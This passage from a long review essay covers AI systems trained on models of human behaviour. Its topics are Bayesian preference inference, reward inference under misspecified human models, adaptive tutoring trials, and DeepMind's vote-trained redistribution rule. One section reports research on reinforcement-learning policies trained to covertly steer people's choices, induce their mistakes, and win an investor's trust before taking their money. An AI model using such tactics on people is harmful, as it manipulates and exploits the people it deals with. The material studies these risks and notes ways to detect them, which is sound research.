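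The shopping result matters most for practical use. The task involved real product descriptions and preferences too varied to list, so no exact Bayesian program could have produced training examples for it. Training directly on shopping conversations still worked better. The hotel task was much closer to the original, with four features per hotel and the same kind of simulated user.

Transfer to people was weaker. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights from five sets of three, and tested the models on these choices. The models trained with Bayesian teaching improved from round to round and did better than those trained with oracle teaching. But the untrained models also did well from the early rounds, though they did not improve, and Bayesian teaching clearly beat them only in some model families. Most people like cheap flights, and language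 models learn this from their training text. The simulated users were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones, so assuming a preference for cheap flights would not have helped the models during Bayesian or oracle teaching.

All the models, including the ideal Bayesian, were less accurate because people's choices did not always match the preferences they had stated. When the choices did match, models trained with Bayesian teaching were much more accurate than models without this training. The taught models also handled inconsistent choices better than the ideal Bayesian did. All three taught models are small and date from 2024, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or those trained to reason at length, would benefit as much.

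### Behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

Every system described so far assumes something about how people make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that such an assumption is unavoidable. The paper describes a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and many different pairs of R and p produce the same behaviour.

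The woman who walks to the bakery may want bread and plan well. She may equally want to avoid the bakery and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would help. Or she may want nothing and walk east out of habit. Watching her longer doesn't show which explanation is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for inferring what a person wants from what she does. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, then "she wants nothing and does this" is among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the program, so the explanation that she wants the opposite is about as simple as the sensible one. An assistant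 that makes no assumption about the planner also can't protect itself by acting cautiously, because for any policy it follows, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

They argue that designers must add "normative assumptions" about wants or planning, which observation alone cannot supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree on who is being irrational. The noisy-rational rule is one such assumption, and it rules out the woman who always does the opposite of what she wants. But it treats errors as random, so if a bias makes someone repeat the same mistake, the rule will count the mistake as a preference.

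The Minecraft study suggests a practical way around part of the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues gave their builders a blueprint, so the researchers knew the goal and could learn from the recordings how people pursue it, including the mistakes they make. This works when researchers can assign the goal, and it assumes that people make mistakes in the same way when they pursue their own goals. Researchers can also ask people what they want, but Qiu and colleagues' participants did not always choose what they had said they preferred, and someone still has to decide whether the statement or the choice was the mistake.

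### How much a wrong human model matters

Even a sensible assumption about people will be partly wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who sees only four steps ahead and heads for a small reward nearby because a much larger one is out of sight. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the person values the two rewards about equally. In simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

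In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model is good enough. Their first result, a discouraging one, concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to fire a rocket engine. They prove that for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, yet whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

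The reply is that such a person would be very strange. The proof constructs someone who behaves like the model except in tiny intervals around exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases with a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising some reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. Under this condition,

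average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model.

The error of the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when the person's actions reveal the reward more clearly. Halving the model's error halves the bound on the error in the reward. The condition is plausible for many biases, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

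Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward, using small grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how the player flew. With simulated biases, such as underestimating chance events or caring too little about the future, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumes expert flying would misread such crashes. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from an expert towards the recorded players, the estimated position became steadily more accurate.

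The evidence from people is limited because the "true" player was a network that imitated all ten of them together, and the observer inferred only one number. The bound also applies to the inferred reward, not to the behavior of a policy that uses it. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments greatly amplify a small disagreement between the inferred reward and the true one, so model exploitation remains possible even when the bound holds.

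## Teaching policies trained on models of how students learn

A tutor has to infer what a student knows from a series of right and wrong answers, much as an assistant has to infer what a person wants. Since the 1960s, psychologists have written equations for how that knowledge changes, and researchers have tested teaching policies derived from them on real students dozens of times. The first such trial was probably in Richard Smallwood's 1962 dissertation on teaching machines.

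### Atkinson's vocabulary experiment

Atkinson (1972), in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary*, used a computer to choose which German word a student should practise next. The choice relied on a model of memory in which every word is in one of three states for a given student:

- In state P, the student knows the word permanently.
- In state T, the student knows it temporarily and may forget it while learning other words.
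- In state U, the student doesn't know it.

The student always translates a word correctly when it is in state P or T, and never when it is in state U. Practising a word in T moves it to P with probability x. Practising a word in U moves it to P with probability y, or to T with probability z. Whenever the student gets another word wrong, a word in T falls back to U with probability f. The fifth parameter, g, is the chance that the student knew the word before the lesson.

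From the student's answers so far, the program calculates the probability that each word is in each state. It assumes that only words in P will survive until a test a week later, so it picks the word most likely to enter P on the next trial. That chance is

x · p_T + y · p_U,

where p_T and p_U are the probabilities that the word is in T or U. Suppose x is 0.4 and y is 0.2. A word with a 0.9 chance of being in P and a 0.1 chance of being in T scores only 0.04. A shakier word, with a 0.5 chance of T and a 0.3 chance of U, scores 0.26, so the program asks for that one. Planning the whole lesson was too slow for the computers of the time, but simulations suggested that looking one trial ahead was nearly as good.

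Atkinson estimated the parameters from a pilot study in which students practised the same 84 words in random order. One version of the program treated all the words as equally hard and used a single set of five parameters. The other used a separate set for each word, 420 parameters in all. In the main experiment, 120 Stanford undergraduates who knew no German took a lesson of about two hours and were tested a week later.

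| Who or what chose the next word | Correct after a week |
|---|---|
| Random order | 38% |
| Program, all words equally hard | 54% |
| The student | 58% |
| Program, separate difficulty for each word | 79% |

During the lesson, the ranking was reversed. The random group gave the most correct answers, and the group that later did best gave the fewest, because the program kept testing them on words they had not yet learned. A policy rewarded for correct answers during the lesson would have favoured random selection, the worst of the four methods.

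This result depended on pilot data as well as the theory. With one set of parameters for all the words, the program did no better than students who chose for themselves. It did better only when the pilot data showed which words were hard. The experiment also tested the model only where it had already been validated, on the same words and the same kind of lesson as the pilot. Atkinson acknowledges that the model leaves out motivation, connections between words and differences between students.

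### Bayesian knowledge tracing

In most school subjects, students apply the same skill to many different problems, so a tutor has to keep track of skills as well as individual facts. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the mid-1990s, tracks skills using Bayes' rule. It assumes that a student either has a skill or doesn't, that all problems requiring the skill are alike, and that students never forget a skill once they have learned it (Bassen, Balaji and colleagues, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*).

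The model has four parameters for each skill: the chance that the student already has it, the chance of learning it from one problem, the chance of guessing correctly without it, and the chance of answering incorrectly despite having it. Suppose these are 0.4, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student answers the first problem correctly.

1. A student who has the skill answers correctly with probability 0.9, and one who lacks it does so with probability 0.2.
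2. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this student had the skill is (0.4 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.
3. If the student lacked the skill, the problem may have taught it. The new estimate is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79.

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.22. A second correct answer raises it to 0.95, the level at which tutoring programs often move on to the next skill. The decision to move on depends heavily on the parameters. If the chance of guessing correctly were 0.4, the student would need four correct answers in a row to reach 0.95, so a program that underestimates guessing will move students on too soon.

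### The trials up to 2018

*Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) bases much of its case for live trials on a 2019 review by Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill. The reviewers had run two experiments with a program that teaches fractions, found no significant benefit in either, and wanted to know whether other researchers had done better.

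They looked for controlled experiments in which a policy chose learning activities for real students. The policy or the model behind it had to be shaped by student data, so they left out programs whose parameters someone had set by hand. Their search, which ran to December 2018, found 41 studies in 34 papers. At least 23 other papers compared policies only on simulated students, and 19 presented a policy learned from old records without trying it on anyone.

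In 21 studies, at least one trained policy did significantly better than every alternative. Four studies found a benefit only for weaker students, four had mixed results and ten found no difference. In one, the trained policy did worse. These figures add up to 40, although the review elsewhere gives the total as 36. The 21 studies are more than half of either total.

The successful studies often reported large effects, of 0.8 standard deviations or more. But 17 of the 24 studies that the review counts as finding some benefit compared the policy only with a random order or with other trained policies that had no record of working well. Only 35 per cent of the studies without a benefit used such weak comparisons. Some of the reported success therefore shows that order matters, not that a trained policy is better than a good teacher's plan.

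The results also depended on what the policy was choosing.

| What the policy chose | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate facts to practise, such as vocabulary | Better than the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies |
| Examples that teach a single concept | Better than at least some alternatives in most studies |
| The type of activity, such as a worked example or a problem to solve | Better overall in 4 of 10 studies, and for weaker students in 4 more |
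| The order of connected topics, as in a fractions course | No study beat all the alternatives |
| Activities that save time or keep people playing a game | Both studies achieved their aim |

Doroudi and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to psychological theory. Policies for teaching facts and concepts drew on models of memory and concept learning that psychologists had developed over decades. For connected topics, researchers had to learn the student model from data alone, and a student's state may depend on everything the student has done so far. Psychologists have long shown that people remember facts better when they space out their practice, but they had no general principle for ordering connected topics.

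It is hard to tell from this comparison whether the results are due to the theory or to the simplicity of the material, because vocabulary is also the simplest material in the table and most of the students were learning it for the first time. Results in real classrooms were much less favourable, with a clear benefit in only three of 15 studies and a benefit for weaker students in four more.

The vocabulary studies provide better evidence because the task stayed much the same while the theory changed. Two of the three failures involved a model without forgetting, which can't be used to predict when a student needs to see a word again. In some studies, policies based on newer theories of memory did better than policies based on Atkinson's. One of these newer policies did better even though its model's parameters were not fitted to data, and this accounts for the one study in which the trained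 policy did worse.

### Testing a policy on several student models

The review also warns against relying on a single student model. Several studies that found no benefit, including one by the reviewers, had tested the policy in advance on one model, and that model overestimated how well the policy would do. Such a test is especially weak when the policy comes from the same model, because the simulated students then fit the policy's assumptions exactly.

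The same three researchers had proposed a remedy in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017). It works as follows:

1. Fit several plausible student models to existing records.
2. Derive a policy from each model, and add simple alternatives such as a fixed order.
3. Simulate every policy on every model and enter the predicted test scores in a table.
4. Take a policy into a live trial only if it does well on models other than its own.

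The scores in this example are invented.

| Policy | Student model A | Student model B | Student model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from model A | 11.0 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Derived from model B | 9.2 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Fixed order | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.0 |

The policy derived from model A has the highest score in the table, but it scores below the fixed order on both of the other models. The policy derived from model B is a safer choice because it scores above the fixed order on all three. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly tested each of their building assistants with all eight simulated builders, and developers of chat assistants can do the same with simulated users that were not used to train the assistant.

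*Robust Evaluation Matrix* illustrates the method with two earlier experiments. In the first trial of the fractions program, more than 300 students each followed one of five policies, and results did not differ significantly between policies. In the other experiment, people had to work out a concept from examples, such as which numbers belong to a hidden category. Policies planned on psychological models generally taught them better than randomly chosen examples, although no single policy did so for every concept. The paper presents these cases as evidence that the matrix can identify both policies that will not help and policies that may. But the researchers already knew the results, so this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

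They then used the matrix to choose a policy for a second trial of the fractions program. The policy gave students the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills they had probably mastered, according to Bayesian knowledge tracing. The student models predicted that it would raise scores on a 16-point test by 0.31 to 2.23 points over the existing policy, and most predicted a gain of at least one point.

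In the trial of 220 fourth- and fifth-grade students, those with the new policy averaged 7.97 points and those with the existing one averaged 8.12. Students with the new policy improved slightly more from the initial test, by 1.55 points compared with 1.32. Neither difference was significant.

The main reason was probably that all the student models estimated how long each problem would take from earlier records, in which students had usually reached the quick problems after a lot of practice. Students took much longer over these problems when they came first. Comparing several models does not reveal an error that they all share. The new students also differed from those in the records.

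### Trials since the review

Researchers still often don't run live trials. Riedmann and colleagues cite a later review of 80 publications on reinforcement learning in education, 37 of which relied on recorded or simulated data. The trials with live students differ in how much they used a student model.

Bassen and colleagues used student models to design the training but trained the policy on real people. They simulated learners with Bayesian knowledge tracing and with a variant in which skill varies continuously, then used these simulated learners to choose the reward and the learning algorithm's settings. They then deployed an untrained policy in a 90-minute linear algebra course for Amazon employees. Of the 1,987 people who enrolled, 1,830 were in the group that trained the policy.

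At its peak, the policy assigned each learner about ten of the 12 activities. By the end, it assigned about four, with no loss in learning. Over the whole trial, the policy's learners improved more than those who did all 12 activities in a fixed order. They improved about as much as those who chose their own activities, and fewer of them dropped out. The two comparison groups were small (91 and 66 people).

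Early participants learned as much as later ones, so the cold start that worried Zhang and colleagues did little harm. This was partly because they had used simulations to find and fix the problem. In earlier versions, the first simulated learners did worse than later ones, so the researchers added a reward that encouraged longer courses at the start. Live training was also unusually practical in this setting, because more than a thousand learners were willing to take part and each activity took about five minutes.

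Riedmann and colleagues consider it impossible to simulate young learners, so they did not use a student model. Their policy controlled an animated owl in a reading app for primary schools. After a child's mistake, the owl could comment on the answer, offer a hint or show the solution. They trained the policy first on records from 144 children and then live, during a five-week trial with 56 children. About half of these children used the trained policy. For the rest, the owl followed a sequence designed by experts.

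Both groups became much better readers, rising on average from about the 36th to the 52nd percentile, with no significant difference between them. The policy was still changing at the end, after about 544 decisions per child. The trial therefore shows how little a policy may learn from a few weeks with real children, though it doesn't show that a student model would have failed. The expert version was also a strong comparison, since an earlier study had found that it improved reading.

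With enough students, a developer can measure directly which kind of help works. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) used data from a million real students to learn which hint or other aid to give when a student answers a particular question wrong. It assessed 43,000 of these hints and other aids. This approach suits a large, established platform better than a new course, which has no such data.

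The strongest recent evidence for planning on a student model comes from a five-month Python course in Taipei. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses the difficulty of each practice problem from four levels. Standard Bayesian knowledge tracing did not suit the course, because students rarely solved a programming problem at the first attempt, often because of a typing error. With the parameters in the example above, its estimate of a student's mastery would stay at about 0.17 if the student always failed at first, however much they had learned.

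Chung and colleagues therefore describe a student by three numbers: initial performance, the highest level the student could reach, and learning speed. A language model provides evidence about these numbers by estimating how many serious attempts the student needed and how good their conversations with the course's chatbot were. The system then repeats three steps:

1. It keeps many possible versions of the student and, after each problem, gives more weight to those that fit the evidence.
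2. It simulates how the student would progress through many different sequences of future problems.
3. It assigns the first problem of the best sequence, then plans again once the student has solved it.

The researchers calibrated the student model on data from a 2024 pilot study, so the policy comes from a model fitted to real students, as in Atkinson's experiment.

For the main trial, Chung and colleagues randomly assigned students at ten high schools to this system or to a fixed easy-to-hard sequence. Everyone had the same chatbot. The analysis includes 770 of the 1,047 participants and excludes the rest for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating. On a written exam without AI, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. They equate this with as much as six to nine months of schooling,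 but Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

The effect is much smaller than many in the 2019 review, but the trial used a tougher comparison than a random order, and the course lasted months. It is unclear how much the student model contributed. According to The Hechinger Report, students with the adaptive sequence practised for about an hour per module, at least twice as long as the others, so some of the gain may come from extra practice. The trial also had no group with a simpler adaptive rule, such as giving a harder problem after each quick success. Students new to Python gained more than those with experience, which fits the review's suggestion that trained policies help most with unfamiliar material. All the students volunteered, and many were highly motivated, so the result may not carry over to students who are struggling at school.

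Conversations are harder to model than problem sequences because a tutor can say almost anything. In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) reduce the conversation to a compact estimate of the student's state and use it to plan the tutor's broad moves. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) use a student model to help evaluate several possible tutor replies. For each reply, a language model predicts the chance that the student will answer correctly, and GPT-4o scores the reply against a list of teaching principles. They then train a small language model to prefer the replies with better scores. The score for teaching principles is important because a tutor could raise the predicted chance of a correct answer simply by asking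 easier questions.

These student models rest on much less evidence than the memory models in the vocabulary studies. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that many recent projects both train and evaluate tutors with simulated students, often using only a simple prompt, and that researchers have rarely measured how closely these simulations resemble real students. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* gives the most reason to doubt results like a tutor's good score on the simulated student it trained with.

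## Steering choices: a policy trained on a model of choice and tested on volunteers

A policy can learn to steer people towards whatever its designer prefers, whereas a tutoring policy steers students towards something they want to learn. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained policies of the first kind for three simple games. They fitted a neural network to people's choices, trained a second system to steer that network, and tested the second system on new volunteers.

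### How the steering policies learned

The method has four steps:

1. Record people's choices in a game in which nobody is trying to steer them.
2. Fit a recurrent neural network to the records. Such a network keeps a running summary of the game, updates it after each move and uses it to predict the player's next choice.
3. Freeze the network and train a policy on it by reinforcement learning. On each move the policy decides what the player will see or win, and it earns reward when the network behaves as the designer wants.
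4. Let the trained policy play with new people.

Training on live people would have been far too slow. For the main game, Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of training settings, each for up to 900,000 steps.

The policy trained by interacting with the fitted network. In two of the games, the network also ran during the live test, tracking each volunteer's choices and passing its updated summary to the policy. An error in the network could therefore lead the policy to learn the wrong tactics in training and then give it an inaccurate summary of the volunteer during the test.

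### Equal rewards, unequal choices

In the main game, a player clicks one of two squares on each of 100 trials and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The researchers pick one square in advance as the target, and the policy earns reward each time the player clicks it. Before every click, the policy decides whether each square holds a prize. It must place exactly 25 prizes on each square over the game, so it can't put every prize on the target.

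Players see only what is behind the square they click, so the policy can influence how many prizes they find. Suppose someone picks the target 70 per cent of the time overall, but 90 per cent just after a run of wins on it. If the 25 prizes on the other square appear at random, this player will find seven or eight. If they all appear just after such runs, the player will find two or three and conclude that the other square is worse.

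Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their network to the choices of 484 people and tested the policy on 157 others. The network picked the target on 76.4 per cent of trials and the volunteers on 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an even split. About three quarters of the effect (20 of 26.4 percentage points) therefore carried over to people. The researchers suggest that the shortfall may reflect differences between the two groups of people. Errors in the network could also explain it, because the policy put the network in situations missing from the records it was fitted to. Those records seem to come from a dataset described in *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)*, in which prizes appeared at random. The network had not been validated on prizes placed to influence anyone.

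Simulated games show some of the policy's tactics. It begins with a run of prizes on the target, then rewards the target only now and then, which keeps the player interested and saves prizes for later. Once the player has settled on the target, it places prizes on the other square, where the player doesn't notice them. If the player strays, it briefly makes the target more generous. Some simulated players tend to return to the target after one unrewarded click on the other square, so the policy puts a prize on the other square immediately after that click.

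The game shows that the policy can steer people, but not that steering leaves them much worse off. A player who always clicks the same square wins 25 prizes, the same number that someone clicking at random can expect.

### Inducing mistakes and building trust

The second game tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. On each of 350 trials, they see a shape and should press the space bar if it is common, such as an orange circle, and do nothing if it is rare, such as a blue triangle. Rare shapes make up 10 per cent of the trials. The policy controlled only the timing of the rare shapes, and it earned reward when people made mistakes. It received no information about how a particular player was doing.

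139 people made 11.7 errors on average with the policy's ordering, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The policy had learned to show more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people in the records made more mistakes, but it spread them out because a short burst of rare shapes might have kept people alert. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test a simple rule, such as moving some rare shapes to the last third of the game, so it is unclear how much the policy added to what anyone could have worked out from the error rates.

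The third game has ten rounds and involves real losses. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and can give any part to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled sum to return. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to the choices of 232 human investors whose trustee made random repayments. They then trained two policies to play the trustee against this network.

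One policy was trained to maximize its own earnings. When it played with 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. It repaid generously at first to win the investor's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

The other policy was rewarded for keeping the gap between the two players' total earnings small. With 155 people, it left a smaller gap than either the selfish policy or random repayments. Whether a round can end equally depends on how much the investor hands over. If the investor hands over 10 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, so that both end the round with 20. If the investor hands over only 4, the investor keeps 16 and the trustee receives 12, so no repayment can make them equal. The fair policy therefore repaid generously in early rounds to encourage larger investments. Both policies used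 the same model of people, and only the reward made one exploitative and the other fair. Other researchers later extended this approach to redistributing money within a group.

### Q-learning and the cross-test

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a policy for the two-square game on a textbook model of learning called Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each option is worth. After each choice it updates the estimate for the option it chose:

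new estimate = old estimate + α × (prize − old estimate).

The learning rate α sets how much one outcome changes an estimate. If α is 0.2 and the estimate for the left square is 0.5, a prize there (counted as 1) raises it to 0.6, and no prize lowers it to 0.4. The estimate for the right square stays the same. On the next trial, the Q-learner is more likely to pick the square with the higher estimate, but it sometimes picks the other. Engineers use Q-learning to train policies, as Dezfouli and colleagues did. Psychologists and neuroscientists use it as a cognitive model of how people learn from rewards.

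The researchers generated choices from 1,000 simulated Q-learners, fitted a network to those choices and trained a policy on that network. They then swapped the two policies, testing each on the network used to train the other. The table shows how often players picked the target.

| Policy trained on | Tested on | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to Q-learners | The same network | 73.8% |
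| Network fitted to Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Network fitted to Q-learners | Network fitted to people | 58.1% |
| Network fitted to people | The same network | 76.4% |
| Network fitted to people | 157 volunteers | 70% |
| Network fitted to people | Network fitted to Q-learners | 55.2% |

Each policy lost most of its effect when tested on the other kind of player. The policy trained on Q-learners still did somewhat better than chance on the network fitted to people, as expected, because people also favour options that have paid off.

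No volunteers played against the policy trained on Q-learners. The *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* shows that both cross-test results, 58.1 and 55.2 per cent, come from fitted networks. The network fitted to people had overestimated its own policy's effect on volunteers by about six points, so the true figure for the policy trained on Q-learners could also differ from 58.1.

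The policy's tactics may explain why its training on Q-learners did not transfer to people. In the first half of the game, it gave only a few prizes on the target and none on the other square. This kept a Q-learner choosing the target 70 to 80 per cent of the time, because its low estimate for the other square changed only when it clicked there. People who win so rarely may search more actively or look for a pattern. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also question whether a few running estimates can both summarize a person's past rewards and drive their next choice.

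### The choice-engineering competition

The two-square game came from a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). The competition was meant to test whether a quantitative model of learning could steer people better than intuition or general psychological principles. Entrants designed ways to place the 25 prizes on each square, and the organisers tested these on live participants. One track required entrants to fix the whole schedule in advance, while the other let them submit a program that reacted to each player's choices.

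There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules. Entrants who have a model can search among them by simulation. Others need a rule of thumb, such as putting the target's prizes first and the other square's prizes last. Dan and Loewenstein tried both approaches on simulated Q-learners before the competition. The Q-learners chose the target 55 per cent of the time under the rule of thumb and 64 per cent under a fixed schedule designed with Q-learning. A schedule designed with a different model, called CATIE, produced 53 per cent. For programs that react to the player, the results were 70 per cent with Q-learning and 52 per cent with CATIE.

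These simulations favoured Q-learning because the players were Q-learners. The ranking of the two models reversed when the organisers ran the entries on people, so a design that works very well on Q-learners can be a poor way to steer people. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a press release, reports that the most effective schedule came from CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration) and significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning. This result seems to concern only the fixed schedules. CATIE assumes that people recall what happened in similar situations, follow trends, repeat their last choice and sometimes explore. The live result supplies some of the evidence missing from Dezfouli and colleagues' cross-test, although it involved different schedules.

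The competition is less conclusive about whether models beat intuition. The press release says that the CATIE schedule also did significantly better than schedules based on intuition alone. But one team that relied on intuition reported in Springer Nature Communities' *Behind RaCaS* that its best fixed schedule led people to choose the target about 64 per cent of the time, a rate not significantly different from that of the track's winner. The press release may be comparing CATIE with intuitive schedules as a group.

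The same team also produced the best entry in either track, a program called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025). At first, every second click on the target wins a prize, then every third, every fourth and every fifth. If the player tries the other square, the pattern stops, and it resumes only when the player commits to the target again. The program places most of the other square's prizes when the player is likely to continue the pattern, so the player will probably miss them, and leaves any remaining ones for the end.

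Players chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, averaged over two slightly different versions of the program. They won about as many prizes as they would have by clicking at random. Players who divided their clicks more evenly won about 28 prizes, compared with 24.6 for the rest, so following the pattern meant winning fewer prizes. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take this as evidence that people value regularity itself, but acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as a wish for control or an aversion to uncertainty.

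RaCaS had almost the same effect on people as Dezfouli and colleagues' policy, although the two were never tested side by side. Training a policy on a fitted network has therefore not been shown to steer people better than a well-designed program based on a hunch. The designers' hunch was to use a pattern, and they got it while trying out fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept making remarks such as "I think I've figured out the logic". A policy trained on Q-learners could not have discovered that people can be steered with a pattern, because a Q-learner has only its two estimates and cannot recognise one.

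### Model error and human weakness

A policy can raise its score in simulation by exploiting either errors in the human model or a real human weakness that the model has captured. The two may look identical during training, but only exploiting a real weakness also works on people. The drop from 73.4 to 58.1 per cent suggests that much of the first policy's success depended on ways in which Q-learners differ from people. The policy trained on the network fitted to people mostly exploited a real weakness, since volunteers also failed to notice the prizes on the square they had stopped clicking.

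A more accurate model therefore leaves fewer errors for a policy to exploit, but it also makes human weaknesses easier to find. In a study with 25 teams of students, *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) found that a policy using a fitted network misled people more than one using a less accurate cognitive model.

Research on vision shows the same pattern with very different models. Engineers have long known that tiny changes to a picture can fool an image-recognition network but hardly affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared standard networks with "robustified" ones, which had learned to resist such changes. They used each kind to design small alterations to photographs, then showed people the altered photographs for a fifth of a second. Alterations designed on standard networks had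 little effect. With the strongest alterations designed on a robustified network, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer, people gave it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 11 per cent expected from guessing among the nine categories.

The robustified networks still see some images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images that pairs of such networks classified differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time. This is partly due to the design, since exactly one network in each pair could match a given answer, but a network that saw as people do should have matched most of their answers.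 A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. A model that captures a real human weakness can therefore still make many errors that a policy could exploit.

A successful live trial shows that the policy's tactics work on people, but not that the human model is correct elsewhere or that the tactics are good for anyone. Dezfouli and colleagues' selfish trustee, for example, also worked on people, and it took their money. Testing a policy on several human models, as *Robust Evaluation Matrix* recommends for tutors, can't rule out a tactic that exploits a weakness shared by people and all the models, because that tactic will pass every test. To prevent such tactics, designers have to change the reward or limit what the policy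 may do.

How far such steering would work outside these games is uncertain. The volunteers in the two-square game made 100 quick choices for a cent per prize, and had little reason to investigate how the prizes were placed. People might be more careful with larger sums, though apps that control rewards can also collect data on their users for much longer. In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked, Dezfouli called the possible implications "quite staggering" and stressed the need for governance. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes using small fitted networks, with only four internal units, to detect reward schedules that covertly steer people, so an accurate model of human weaknesses could also help protect them.

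## A redistribution rule trained on virtual players

In the choice-steering experiments, the designer decided what people should choose. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used a similar method but rewarded the policy for winning people's votes. They trained the policy, a rule for dividing the proceeds of a group investment, on networks that imitated human players. They trained a second rule on simulated players who care only about their own earnings, then had live people choose between the two.

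### The investment game

Four people play ten rounds. In every round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive a smaller or equal amount, which is the same for all three. Each player puts some coins into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players. There are three standard rules:

- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share.
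- The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what that player put in.
- The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that players put in.

Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the other three players each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Payout to richest player | Payout to each of the others | Richest player's total |
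|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin put in, so each player earns more by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in. When people played under this rule, their contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule removes that incentive but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player in the example would have ended up with more by keeping all 10 coins. Real players in this position contributed less when the others were poorer, which left less for everyone to share.

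### Training a rule to win votes

Koster and colleagues looked for a more popular rule in four steps:

1. They collected human play. The training data came to 4,809 ten-round games, played under a variety of rules.
2. They fitted virtual players to these games. A recurrent network predicted how many coins a player would put in next, based on everyone's coins, contributions and payouts so far.
3. They trained a redistribution rule on the virtual players by reinforcement learning. Its reward was the number of votes it would win against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among the standard rules and mixtures of them.
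4. They tested the trained rule on new people, added those games to the data and repeated the process.

The third step took 10,000 updates with 1,024 simulated games each, or about ten million games.

The virtual players were both partner and judge. The network supplied the contributions that the rule had to divide, and a separate formula supplied the votes:

P(vote for A) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.4(R_A − R_B))).

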